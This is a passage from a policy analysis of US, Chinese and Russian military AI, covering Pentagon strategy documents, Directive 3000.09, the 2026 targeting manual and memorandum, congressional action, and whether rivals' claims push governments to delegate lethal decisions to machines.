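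The commissioners based their case for AI defenses on how fast an attack might arrive. A missile takes the same time to arrive whether a Chinese officer or a Chinese program launched it, so their argument did not depend on China delegating launch decisions to AI. They also wanted the United States to reaffirm that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek matching commitments from Russia and China.

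The Pentagon's 2025 report on China, published on December 23, concentrates on the year's developments and omits the general background of earlier editions, according to Erickson's *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (2025). The department reported that China had narrowed the American lead in large language models during 2024. It judged these models useful for coding, influence operations and "question-answering tasks to assist military decision-making", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China's military notes Beijing's progress on LLMs* (2025). It also listed unmanned systems, intelligence and decision-making assistance among China's military investments in AI.

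The specialists who follow the PLA for Congress were thus describing decision support in headquarters. In the same month, the Pentagon took a similar step by launching GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial language models.

The Pentagon's 2025 report also describes what China "believes" about the future of warfare. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings from the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, the report says that in China's view "the next revolution in military affairs will occur when militaries transition" to intelligentized warfare. A week later, *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, said the Pentagon had highlighted the PLA's commitment to "increasing its reliance" on AI. The headline of Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly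 vulnerable* (2025) emphasized the danger to the American homeland and did not address what the PLA lets its software do.

### The January 2026 strategy

In a six-page memorandum issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). "Military AI is going to be a race for the foreseeable future", he wrote, "and therefore speed wins." The memorandum mentions "AI-enabled adversaries", an "AI arms race" and an enemy that American updates must outpace, but gives no evidence about any particular rival. It also describes the United States as ahead, with a lead that American forces "must build on".

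Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. If he used the word as AI safety researchers do, he was accepting systems with somewhat wrong aims in order to move faster. He may instead have meant agreement among offices and policies. Elsewhere in the memorandum he used "aligned" and "aligns" in that sense, once about matching the president's AI plan and once about policies that must match his own orders. The surrounding sentences, about learning speed and adoption rates, fit either meaning.

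Under Hegseth's instructions, new commercial models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. Microsoft took 18 months to put GPT-4 on the government's secure cloud, according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. A month leaves little time to find out how a new model behaves in unusual conditions. Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible barriers. He did not mention Directive 3000.09, which is department policy, not law, and it is unclear whether the board could waive the senior reviews it requires.

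Hegseth's memorandum requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. This removes the limits that companies such as Anthropic had tried to place on autonomous weapons, though it does not order anyone to build or use them. One of the memorandum's seven leading projects is an "Agent Network" for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth did not specify which of those steps a person must approve, so the memorandum makes delegation to AI easier without authorizing it.

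These documents make different claims about rivals and use those claims for different purposes. The last row covers the targeting manual that the military approved in April 2026.

| Document | Claim about rivals | Kind of claim | Used to argue for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Offset speeches, 2014–2016 | Authoritarian states will drift toward full automation | Prediction of delegation | Money and speed, with looser authority as a possible response |
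| AI commission, 2021 | Rivals' AI-enabled attacks will outpace human defenders | Capability | Money, speed and no treaty ban |
| Pentagon reports on China, 2020 and 2025 | China is investing in AI, including decision assistance | Capability and plans to build it | Nothing directly; Congress requires them |
| TRADOC handbook, 2025 | AI will support PLA decisions | Planned capability | Better training |
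| AI strategy, January 2026 | Unnamed adversaries have AI | Capability | Speed and fewer barriers |
| Targeting manual, April 2026 | Adversaries are making "advances in AI" | Capability | Possibly looser authority |

Work made the earliest and strongest claim about rivals delegating authority to machines, before most of the Chinese writing on machine command existed. The manual comes closest to supporting looser American authority, and the sentence Bloomberg quoted mentions only adversaries' advances. An official can therefore argue for American delegation because of a rival's capabilities, without believing that the rival has delegated anything. If officials usually reason this way, a Chinese promise to keep people in command would do little to slow American automation, because the Chinese weapons would be just as fast.

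### Analysts who read the texts more cautiously

Some American specialists make clear whose beliefs they are reporting, a distinction that summaries lose. In its survey of 52 Chinese articles, CNA attributed many of its findings to "some PRC writers", leaving open that others may disagree. Kania (2021) wrote that Chinese military leaders "believe" war is evolving toward its intelligentized form. She also cited Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then director of the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, who called military AI a strategic opportunity to overtake rivals on a sharp turn. His remark implies that he believed China was behind.

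Specialists have also warned against assuming that China will use AI as the United States would. Kania wrote in a 2017 essay that PLA strategists expected many of the same applications of AI as Americans did, but that their thinking about its use "could diverge from that of the U.S." because the PLA has its own strategic culture and way of studying war. A paper published by Japan's Ministry of Defense goes further. Its author expects China to use AI quite differently from what most American and allied discussion assumes, chiefly to control an enemy's will directly. If so, Americans who look for autonomous weapons may be watching the wrong programs.

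Warning analysts against mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival resembles the United States, does not always reduce alarm. Robert Work assumed that authoritarian states were unlike the United States, so he expected more automation from them. *Decoding the Virtual Dragon* (Thomas 2007), a study for the Army, found Chinese ways of thinking about information warfare "quite different from US paradigms". By 2020 Thomas's emphasis on Chinese stratagems had led him to dismiss a modest white paper. Analysts who avoid mirror-imaging still need evidence of how a rival differs.

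The similarities can mislead too. CSBA noticed that Chinese theorists' term "algorithmic warfare" closely parallels a phrase Work used. Chinese officers read American speeches, so a familiar idea in a PLA journal may be copied from an American one and should not count as independent evidence that the idea is right.

### Whether the threat or the budget comes first

Officials who already want a program have an obvious reason to cite China, because members of Congress who disagree about most things will fund efforts to stay ahead of it. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, similarly argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments and AI companies invoke the AI race to justify dropping safeguards on civilian AI. He thinks this argument survives because it serves them, since companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. OpenAI,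 for example, told the American government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030.

Abiri does not discuss who may fire a weapon, but parts of the military record fit his account. Hegseth asked for faster contracting, more computing power and access to data, which the department would want whoever the rival was. By Al Majalla's count, his strategy was the department's third in four years for accelerating AI. The Army command that sponsored Thomas's study plans future forces and would gain from a larger threat. Work's program began in 2014, before Chinese officers had written much about machine command, so their articles cannot have prompted it.

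Abiri also argues against racing. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that a government that races gives up lasting safety for a short-lived lead. Hegseth could reply that a lead that disappears so quickly is a reason to keep moving. That reply is somewhat convincing for ordinary equipment but less so for command authority, because an army that already has better models gains little from letting them decide unless human decisions are what slow it down.

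There is also good evidence that officials are sincerely worried. Hagel and Work had reason to fear China's missiles and ships, whatever PLA officers wrote about algorithms. The Pentagon's China specialists qualified their claims in ways that would not help anyone win funding. The Army wrote its handbook to train soldiers and has planned a Russian companion volume, according to the U.S. Army's *New Army publication informs force about Chinese threat*. The AI commission's proposal on nuclear weapons would have cost almost nothing and involved no purchases. People in the same department can believe in a threat and also exaggerate it to win funds, so both explanations may be true of the same speech.

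Several kinds of evidence could show which matters more:

- **Dates.** Internal drafts would show whether a program office asked for a system before or after it received intelligence about a rival's. A request that came first and gained its paragraph on China later would support the budget explanation.
- **Reactions to good news.** Americans have learned of purges and poor data in the PLA. If the threat drives American plans, such findings should sometimes reduce or redirect a request. If budgets drive them, officials will keep the request and look for another justification.
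- **The design of programs.** A response to the PLA should exploit its particular weaknesses, for instance by deceiving its sensors or jamming its links. A list of projects that would read the same with any other country's name in it probably has other origins.
- **Private assessments.** Historians can eventually compare what officials told Congress with what they told each other.

The two explanations predict different American responses to Chinese restraint, so it matters for the ratchet which one is right. If officials are reacting to a threat, credible evidence that the PLA keeps people in charge of firing could make some of them more willing to keep American limits, at least where speed is not the main concern. If they are seeking funds for things they want anyway, such evidence would change their speeches more than their plans. Even then, Chinese planners might take those speeches at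 face value.

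## How Chinese and Russian writers describe American automation

Rival militaries can push each other to give AI more authority only if each watches what the other does. Chinese officers have paid close attention to the Pentagon's use of AI for more than thirty years. But a writer who studies American automation may conclude that his own side must also hand decisions to machines, that it should jam or deceive the American systems, or that everyone needs limits. Only the first conclusion adds directly to the pressure to delegate.

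### Who borrowed from whom

The PLA learned networked command largely by watching the United States use it. After the Gulf War of 1991 and NATO's Kosovo campaign of 1999, Chinese military academics studied network-centric warfare, an American concept in which linked sensors, headquarters and weapons let a force see and strike faster. According to Kania's 2025 study of Chinese command, the PLA then developed joint datalinks, probably modeled on American and NATO ones. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, credits the Iraq War with turning the PLA toward joint operations and eventually toward the theater commands it set up in 2015 and 2016. Kania stresses that the PLA adapted what it learned rather than simply copying it, building more backups into its systems and recognizing that an enemy can lose the networks it depends on.

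During the Kosovo campaign, American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Beijing at first believed the attack was deliberate, and some in the PLA still describe it that way. Kania writes that the bombing pushed Chinese leaders to speed up work on a range of weapons meant to exploit a stronger enemy's weaknesses. If an AI system picked the wrong building, a rival would have to guess whether a person or the software had chosen it, and might again prepare as if the attack were deliberate.

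American leaders started the Third Offset partly because China and Russia were building better battle networks. PLA strategists tracked it closely from the beginning, according to an analysis from the Hoover Institution. They were studying an American reaction to Chinese forces that had themselves reacted to American ones.

| Date | American or other Western event | Chinese response or parallel |
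|---|---|---|
| 1991–1999 | Networked forces win in the Gulf and over Kosovo | Military academics study network-centric warfare |
| November 2014 | Hagel announces the search that becomes the Third Offset | PLA strategists follow it from the start |
| January 2016 | | A *PLA Daily* author announces the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution |
| March–August 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Officers discuss the match at a workshop, and the Joint Staff Department calls for AI in joint command |
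| July 2017 | | The government's AI plan includes support for command decisions |
| 2019–2020 | "Joint all-domain command" and "decision-centric warfare" enter American use | The 2019 white paper puts intelligentized warfare "on the horizon" |
| August 2023 | The Pentagon announces Replicator, a plan for thousands of cheap drones | Chinese drone programs are already about a decade old |

AlphaGo made the Chinese idea more urgent but did not originate it, since the January 2016 article appeared about six weeks before AlphaGo's match that year. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes the program's victories over the Chinese champion Ke Jie at Wuzhen in May 2017, two months before the government published its AI plan. The Joint Staff Department, which serves the Central Military Commission, had already asked in August 2016 for AI, big data and cloud computing in the PLA's joint command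 system. The capability that impressed these officers was commercial. A London company owned by Google built AlphaGo, and no armed force had given it a decision to make.

Two American ideas came too late to have inspired the Chinese concept. Joint all-domain command and control is the Pentagon's plan to connect every service's sensors to every service's weapons. Decision-centric warfare means winning by deciding faster than the enemy and complicating his choices. Chinese aerospace researchers have taken decision-centric warfare as a sign that American military thinking had already entered the phase of intelligent war. American officials were meanwhile citing Chinese texts as a sign that Chinese military thinking had entered that phase.

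The PLA also took the terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" from American debate, but gave them less moral weight. Kania found that Chinese writers were relatively pragmatic about human control. They asked which arrangement would work best in battle and did not treat traditional forms of control as an absolute requirement.

### The killing of Soleimani as a Chinese lesson

In April 2024 the U.S. Naval War College's China Maritime Studies Institute translated an article from *People's Navy*, the PLA Navy's official newspaper. Zhao and Su (2024), in *Dominating the Battlefield*, were explaining to Chinese sailors what intelligent unmanned weapons can do that older ones cannot. Their reasoning about fast strikes goes like this:

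1. Ordinary unmanned systems follow a program or remote commands. They adapt poorly and can attack only fixed or fairly slow targets, in favorable conditions.
2. Intelligent systems can search, identify, decide and act without control from the rear, "based on operational authority given beforehand".
3. Valuable targets appear suddenly and briefly, so a drone that decides for itself avoids the delay of sending information back and waiting for orders.
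4. The United States showed the value of this in January 2020, when a "semi-intelligent" MQ-9 Reaper drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the commander of Iran's Quds Force, in Baghdad.

The second step describes standing authority almost exactly, and the authors present it as an advantage. No other Chinese text discussed here comes as close to drawing a lesson about delegation from an American operation.

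Zhao and Su get several things right about the strike. The Reaper can stay in the air for many hours, so it was over Baghdad before Soleimani arrived. The Americans knew from other intelligence where to look, and they had only a short time to strike. President Trump had also authorized the killing before Soleimani's plane landed.

But he gave that authority to people. A Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator, who fly it over a satellite link and fire its missiles. The strike killed Soleimani despite the delay that Zhao and Su want to remove. In their scheme, the Reaper belongs with the remotely controlled weapons of the first step. Conditions in Baghdad favored such weapons, since nobody was shooting at the drone and there is no sign that anyone jammed its link. The case supports the value of long endurance, good intelligence and early permission for a human crew. Evidence of a need for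 autonomy would have to come from a strike that failed because the crew was too slow or lost contact.

An official naval newspaper also told readers that a palm-sized autonomous attack robot, the "Killer Bee", went on display at a United Nations weapons conference in November 2017, with wide-angle cameras, tactical sensors and "three explosives". This is almost certainly the drone in *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons showed at that meeting. The drone in the film carries three grams of explosive. The newspaper seems to have mistaken a warning about a possible weapon for a report of a real one, and sailors who believed it would think foreign automation was years more advanced than it was.

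The American introduction to the translation also overstated autonomy. In it, Captain Christopher Sharman, the institute's director, wrote that intelligent systems increase flexibility "by eliminating the need for command and control". Zhao and Su had kept a commander, who gives authority beforehand. An American who read only the introduction would think China wanted more autonomy than Zhao and Su had described, just as their Chinese readers came away thinking the Reaper was more autonomous than it is.

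### What Chinese analysts saw in Iran

The US-Israeli air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, gave Chinese analysts far more to study than one drone strike. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to American officials, the Pentagon relied on its decision-support system, Maven, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

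On April 23 a *PLA Daily* commentator called the campaign a "turning point". According to Liu, in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the commentator wrote that AI had for the first time run through the entire cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to assessment of the results. He concluded that rapid adoption was "inevitable" and that the PLA needed it to gain the advantage. But the uses he singled out for the PLA were mainly situational awareness and early warning, meaning software that tracks an enemy, predicts his intentions and raises an alert. A force could adopt all of this without changing who gives the order to fire.

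Other writers saw a larger change. Tye Graham, a retired American officer, surveyed their work in Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026). Xu Fangming of the Academy of Military Science wrote on April 13 of a shift from "human-led linear killing" toward AI-enabled kill webs. A kill chain follows fixed steps from finding a target to hitting it, while a kill web can pass the target to whichever sensor or weapon is available. If Xu meant that people no longer led the killing in Iran, he went beyond what American officials have described. Theorists at the National University of Defense Technology likewise started from Maven and extended the argument to autonomous attacks, which Klare does not report among Maven's uses.

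Kuang Lasheng, also of the Academy of Military Science, was more cautious. He thought American software worked quickly because people had spent years recruiting sources, intercepting signals, mapping daily routines and rehearsing. He warned that even powerful algorithms are of little value when their information is unreliable or old. A PLA commander who accepted this would spend money on spies and satellites before changing any rule about firing.

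Graham's main finding is that the war confirmed what Chinese researchers already believed, and much of the work he cites predates it. He also says these publications don't prove that the PLA has changed its doctrine, forces or purchases. If American AI mostly confirms Chinese plans, it did not cause them, though it helps their supporters argue for funding. The PLA's message to the wider public was different. The Cipher Brief describes five lessons from the strikes that the PLA posted on social media, and those it quotes concern superior firepower, self-reliance, "blind faith in peace" and an "enemy within", not algorithms.

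### Attacking the network

Many of the same researchers were at least as interested in breaking American systems as in matching them. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, also of the Academy of Military Science, wrote about disrupting the networks that make advanced weapons effective instead of matching an opponent platform for platform. PLA theorists have long expected an enemy's command and sensor networks to be the main targets in a war, and Kania reports that they favor attacking these networks aggressively enough to cause paralysis.

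AI has added data centers to the targets that Chinese writers discuss. In April 2026 two scholars at China's National Defense University listed them with ports, pipelines and airfields as places whose loss would weaken an enemy's whole combat system. A month later a think tank with ties to China's Ministry of State Security drew particular attention to commercial cloud and data centers because of AI's role in intelligence and strikes. An American commander who relies on commercial AI therefore gives China a reason to attack civilian buildings.

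Replicator drew a similar response. The Pentagon announced it in August 2023, the same month its Pacific command first used the term "Hellscape" for a Taiwan Strait full of unmanned weapons. China's Defence Ministry spokesman said supporters of the idea should "prepare themselves to burn in hell". Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, found that many Chinese military experts took it much more seriously. They respected the core idea of using many cheap drones, and some thought the United States also meant to weaken China's will to attack Taiwan and force it into expensive countermeasures. They proposed lasers on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and strikes on American supply lines.

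The respect is unsurprising, because the Americans were partly following China with Replicator. A US deputy defense secretary presented the program as a way to overcome the PLA's advantage in mass, and analysts told Lau, in *Is US replicating what China’s been doing for a decade*, that it resembled what China had been doing for the previous ten years.

None of the countermeasures Easton lists requires China to give machines more authority, which counts against the ratchet. Some could still contribute to it indirectly. If Chinese jammers cut the links between American operators and their drones, American commanders would have the same motive Russia had with the V2U to let the drones choose targets after launch. Defending against swarms also puts pressure on the defender to give machines more authority. Wang reports in *China’s military will need structural change to fend off drone threats*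 that three analysts writing in *PLA Daily* in 2025 called for specialized counter-drone units and expected fights between swarms and counter-swarm forces to become a battle of algorithms. An officer approving each shot against hundreds of incoming drones would be overwhelmed. In 2019 Yuan and his co-authors already wanted to give software permission to fire in air defense. This pressure would come from the number of American drones, and it would be the same if a person were steering each one.

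### Russian news and Russian argument

The American targeting manual of April 2026 has a sentence on adversaries' AI, which gives Russian officers an obvious opening to reply in kind. The Russian coverage instead reports the American position. Life.ru, a Russian news site, translated the sentence faithfully. It said that at present an operator always makes the decision, and that the new principles allow a move to systems in which AI starts actions itself under human observation. It also reported a Pentagon official's assurance that current technology does not select and strike targets on its own.

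Life.ru described this more accurately than Sputnik's Chinese-language service, which reported the manual's human monitoring as human control. But both are news reports, and the officials Life.ru cites are American, so neither shows how the Russian General Staff interprets the manual or whether anyone there wants to respond to it.

An article in *Military Thought* that cited the manual and then proposed looser Russian rules would be evidence of the fourth link. Putin's comparison with the West in June 2026 and the officers' comparisons with Ukraine fall well short of that. The manual also can't explain Russia's most autonomous weapon, the V2U, because Ukraine was recovering V2Us without modems six months before the Americans approved the manual.

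### Calls for limits

On March 11, 2026, a reporter asked the Chinese Defence Ministry about American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, and about the Pentagon's break with Anthropic over its demand that AI companies allow unrestricted military use of their products. Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin answered that "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" could cause people to lose control of the technology and make the film *The Terminator* come true. He called for international rules centered on the United Nations.

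Civilian commentary in China took the same position. For *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic*, in the state-run China Daily, Yang (2026) consulted scholars and other experts who warned that rushing AI into lethal weapons could start a global arms race and wanted clear red lines. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai examined the Pentagon's January strategy and its repeated emphasis on speed, and described the Anthropic dispute as the point at which the question of boundaries became hard to avoid. These writers concluded that somebody should restrain American automation. Because they were responding to an American company's refusal as well as to American policy, Chinese readers learned that Americans disagreed about autonomous weapons.

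The English and Chinese versions of Jiang's answer differ in the ministry's bilingual transcript. In the English, he says that people must have primacy in military uses of AI "and that all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese has only the first statement. China Daily (2026) put the clause about weapons in the opening sentence of its English report. Foreigners therefore read a commitment about weapons that the ministry did not give its own officers in the same statement. A translator may have added the phrase from an earlier Chinese diplomatic text, and the ministry may well stand by it, but the English sentence is not good evidence of a rule that binds the PLA.

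Chinese conduct since then gives the call for limits modest support at best. Six weeks after Jiang spoke, *PLA Daily* cited the same war to argue for faster adoption. The two positions are compatible, since an army can want quicker software and still object to algorithms that kill on their own. China then abstained in the October UN vote on autonomous weapons. That does not show Jiang was insincere, because a government can favor limits and dislike a particular text, but it left American officials who might have wanted to test his offer little basis for doing so.

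## Changes to the rules on who may decide to use force, 2012 to 2026

China's Defence Ministry called for limits on military AI in March 2026, but its statement did not change what Chinese officers may let a machine do. Written rules are better evidence than such statements because they bind a government's own forces and carry a date, an author and often a stated reason. If rivals push each other into delegating, we would expect governments to loosen their rules soon after a rival does, name the rival as the reason, and seldom reverse the change.

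The table lists the main public steps since 2012. "Looser" means that a machine may do more without a person's approval, or that officers face fewer checks before allowing this. Most entries are American because the United States publishes far more of its rules than China or Russia, so the table cannot show which country has delegated the most authority to machines.

| Date | Step | Direction | Reason given |
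|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | Tighter | Fewer accidental attacks |
| November 2020 | Chinese trial outline for joint operations | Unknown, text secret | Not public |
| 2021–2022 | Chinese diplomatic papers on military AI | No binding rule | Safety and the laws of war |
| 2022 | Russian concept for military AI | No known grant of authority | Developing AI for the armed forces |
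| January 2023 | Revised Directive 3000.09 | Mixed | Technology, reorganization, security environment |
| October 2024 | President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security | Tighter | Risks to safety and rights |
| November 2024 | US-China statement on nuclear weapons | Unchanged | Risks of military AI |
| December 2025 | US law on waivers of the directive | Slightly tighter | Reporting to Congress |
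| January 2026 | Pentagon AI strategy | Looser for suppliers' limits | Speed, unnamed adversaries |
| April 2026 | US targeting doctrine | Unchanged, but foresees looser | Speed, adversaries' AI |
| June 2026 | President Trump's memorandum | Orders a rewrite and drops Biden's limits | Bureaucracy, competitors' conduct |
| June 2026 | Senate committee's defense bill | Tighter if it becomes law | Defining human judgment |
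| September 2026 | Planned US Autonomous Warfare Command | Unchanged | Pace of war, cheap weapons |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, on November 21, 2012. FAS reported that its stated purpose was to make failures that could lead to "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

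The Pentagon has not clearly defined "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The phrase applies to the use of force as a whole, not to each shot. The commander who marked a square for the coastal battery exercised some judgment, and the officials who review the weapon decide whether it was enough.

The Department of Defense's 2012 text sets out two senior reviews. Before development, officials must establish that the design leaves room for human judgment, and that the weapon will finish an engagement in the time its commander intends or else stop or request instructions. They also check the safeguards, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, they examine the test results, the training, the controls and a full legal review. The deputy secretary can waive all of this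 except the legal review in cases of urgent military need.

The Department of Defense updated titles and references in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2017 and revised its substance in January 2023. Several of the 2023 changes affect authority.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of testing | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | "Provide sufficient confidence" | Looser |
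| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Local defense of staffed bases and vehicles | Also defense by networked weapons located elsewhere, and defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Looser |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and area | Tighter |
| Changes to an approved weapon | New tests | New senior review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially | Tighter |
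| AI | No separate rules | Pentagon's ethical principles for AI | Tighter |

The exemption is the most direct change to who may decide to use force. Suppose a base expects a volley of missiles, and the battery best placed to stop them is thirty kilometers away and can fire on its own under an operator's supervision. In 2012 that battery would probably have needed senior review, because it was not defending its own position. Since 2023 it has not needed that review, but it must still target equipment and not people, and a person must still be able to stop it.

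The Pentagon presented the revision as modest. Its announcement, copied in MilitarySpot's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), said the core of the directive was unchanged and attributed the update to technology, the department's structure and the "security environment". That phrase may allude to China or Russia, but the announcement names neither. Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible policy office, told Breaking Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure was meant to encourage commanders and project managers to go ahead, since they would now know how to get a weapon approved.

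It is hard to tell how much autonomy this procedure has allowed. The published rule does not show whether senior officials have approved no weapons or dozens, and *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons.

There is better evidence about the 2023 revision's main tightening, the principles for AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that some of the projects identify targets automatically. The investigators asked one official from each project about six guidelines for responsible AI that the department issued in 2021. Four said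 their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The guidelines are a memo, not a formal instruction, and only three of the ten posts in the office that teaches them were filled in February 2026. Ten officials are a small sample, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Even so, a rule can become looser in practice when most posts in the office that teaches it are empty.

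### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The revised targeting manual has a new chapter on the future of targeting, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and predicts that this will evolve toward "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At the coastal battery, the officer would then watch a countdown instead of approving the strike. The manual also mentions completely autonomous systems, which would include a battery that fires while the officer is asleep.

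The paper also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. It tells the military to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes, whatever tools they use.

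The forecast does not authorize anything. A commander who wanted to use a fully autonomous weapon the next day would still need rules of engagement that allowed its use and a weapon that had passed the review under Directive 3000.09 or was exempt from it. But officers can learn from the manual what to expect, and a staff that wants to buy such a weapon can now cite it.

A Pentagon official responded to the Bloomberg report by saying, in substance, that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This agrees with the manual's description of current practice, but whether the claim holds depends on what counts as AI. The Navy's Phalanx gun has for decades been able to find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once its crew switches it to automatic. It is an autonomous weapon by the directive's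 definition, though most people would not call its software AI, and the official may not have counted an incoming missile as a target to "strike".

The speed of war and adversaries' AI were not the only reasons for the change. A Joint Staff spokesperson described a "multi-year process" that drew on exercises, war games and a forecast of the security environment. If the drafting took years, most of it came before Ukraine recovered Russian V2U drones without modems the previous autumn. None of the quoted passages mentions a particular weapon, so the change may not have been a reaction to those drones, although the timing would fit.

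### The June 2026 memorandum and the missing directive

President Trump comes closest to the ratchet argument in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 5, 2026). He complains that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors used AI and autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and he orders the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

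This claim concerns how rivals use their systems as well as what those systems can do, and it appears in the same document as an order to revise an American rule. But Trump names no country and gives no example. He contrasts the competitors' conduct with American values and promises "rigorous oversight". He argues that the United States should move faster than its competitors, not that it should supervise its machines as little as he says they do.

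The memorandum does not specify whether the new directive should tighten or loosen the rules. The directive must ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals, so software could not formally become a link in it. AI must also be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A system that strikes after a countdown unless an officer watching it intervenes would meet that standard, so the Pentagon could comply fully and still stop requiring a person to approve each strike.

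The memorandum requires AI to be "steerable", and defines this as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to what AI safety researchers mean by alignment. The memorandum directs agencies to prioritize research on steerability if Congress provides the money. It does not explain how a reviewer would tell whether a weapon had the right objectives or only behaved well in tests.

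The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. No new directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest available. The Pentagon cleared both earlier versions for public release, which suggests that the new one is late, but officials may have finished it and withheld it, as they did with the targeting manual.

The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the memorandum could herald a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system. If the Pentagon did that, it could tighten the directive by extending its checks to decision support, which they do not now cover.

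In June 2026, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the Pentagon how an updated directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops (Gallego 2026). He saw adversaries as a reason to move more slowly, warning that they might deliberately trigger accidents by manipulating systems that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He also warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after an accident.

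The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive, whose first two versions were more than ten years apart. Annual reviews make it easier to correct rules that are too strict or too loose. But Trump also told the agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", so reviewers will have standing instructions to look for rules to remove and none to look for earlier changes that went too far.

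### Congress

Congress has mostly moved toward tighter rules. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* deals with notifying Congress of waivers of Directive 3000.09. It leaves the deputy secretary's power to grant waivers in place but makes it harder to use without Congress knowing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027, finished on June 10, 2026, would go much further. According to the Arms Control Association, it would write the directive's review into law and spell out what human judgment requires. People would have to supervise a system and be able to intervene, stop it, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would have to record how it chose its targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

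Read literally, these conditions would rule out drones like the later V2U, which nobody could contact after launch, but the 2023 directive would let senior officials approve such a weapon. The difference would matter most when communications are jammed.

The committee's draft tightens the rules on autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee's Republican majority accepted it in the same month that Trump complained about competitors' lack of oversight. Enforcement may prove weaker than the text, because the draft gives much of the testing work to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

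A law would be harder to reverse than the current policy. A deputy secretary signed each version of Directive 3000.09, and a successor can replace it the same way, while a law stays in force until Congress changes it. But the committee's text is still a draft, and Congress could drop these sections from the final act.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. The documents behind it are about procurement and organization, although the name suggests that the United States has handed some part of war to machines. According to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the command is meant to fix an acquisition system that cannot keep up with technological change. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes Hegseth giving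 the pace of war and the spread of cheap, precise weapons as his reasons.

His memorandum of the same day created Project Agincourt, the office that is to set up the command. Hegseth named it after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army. The office grew out of a post for managing unmanned systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported the creation of that post in July. The office's work covers investment, staffing, testing and purchasing, according to the National Law Review. MeriTalk reported an October 19 letter in which the office's leaders promised that the Pentagon would choose which systems to buy in large numbers based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat.

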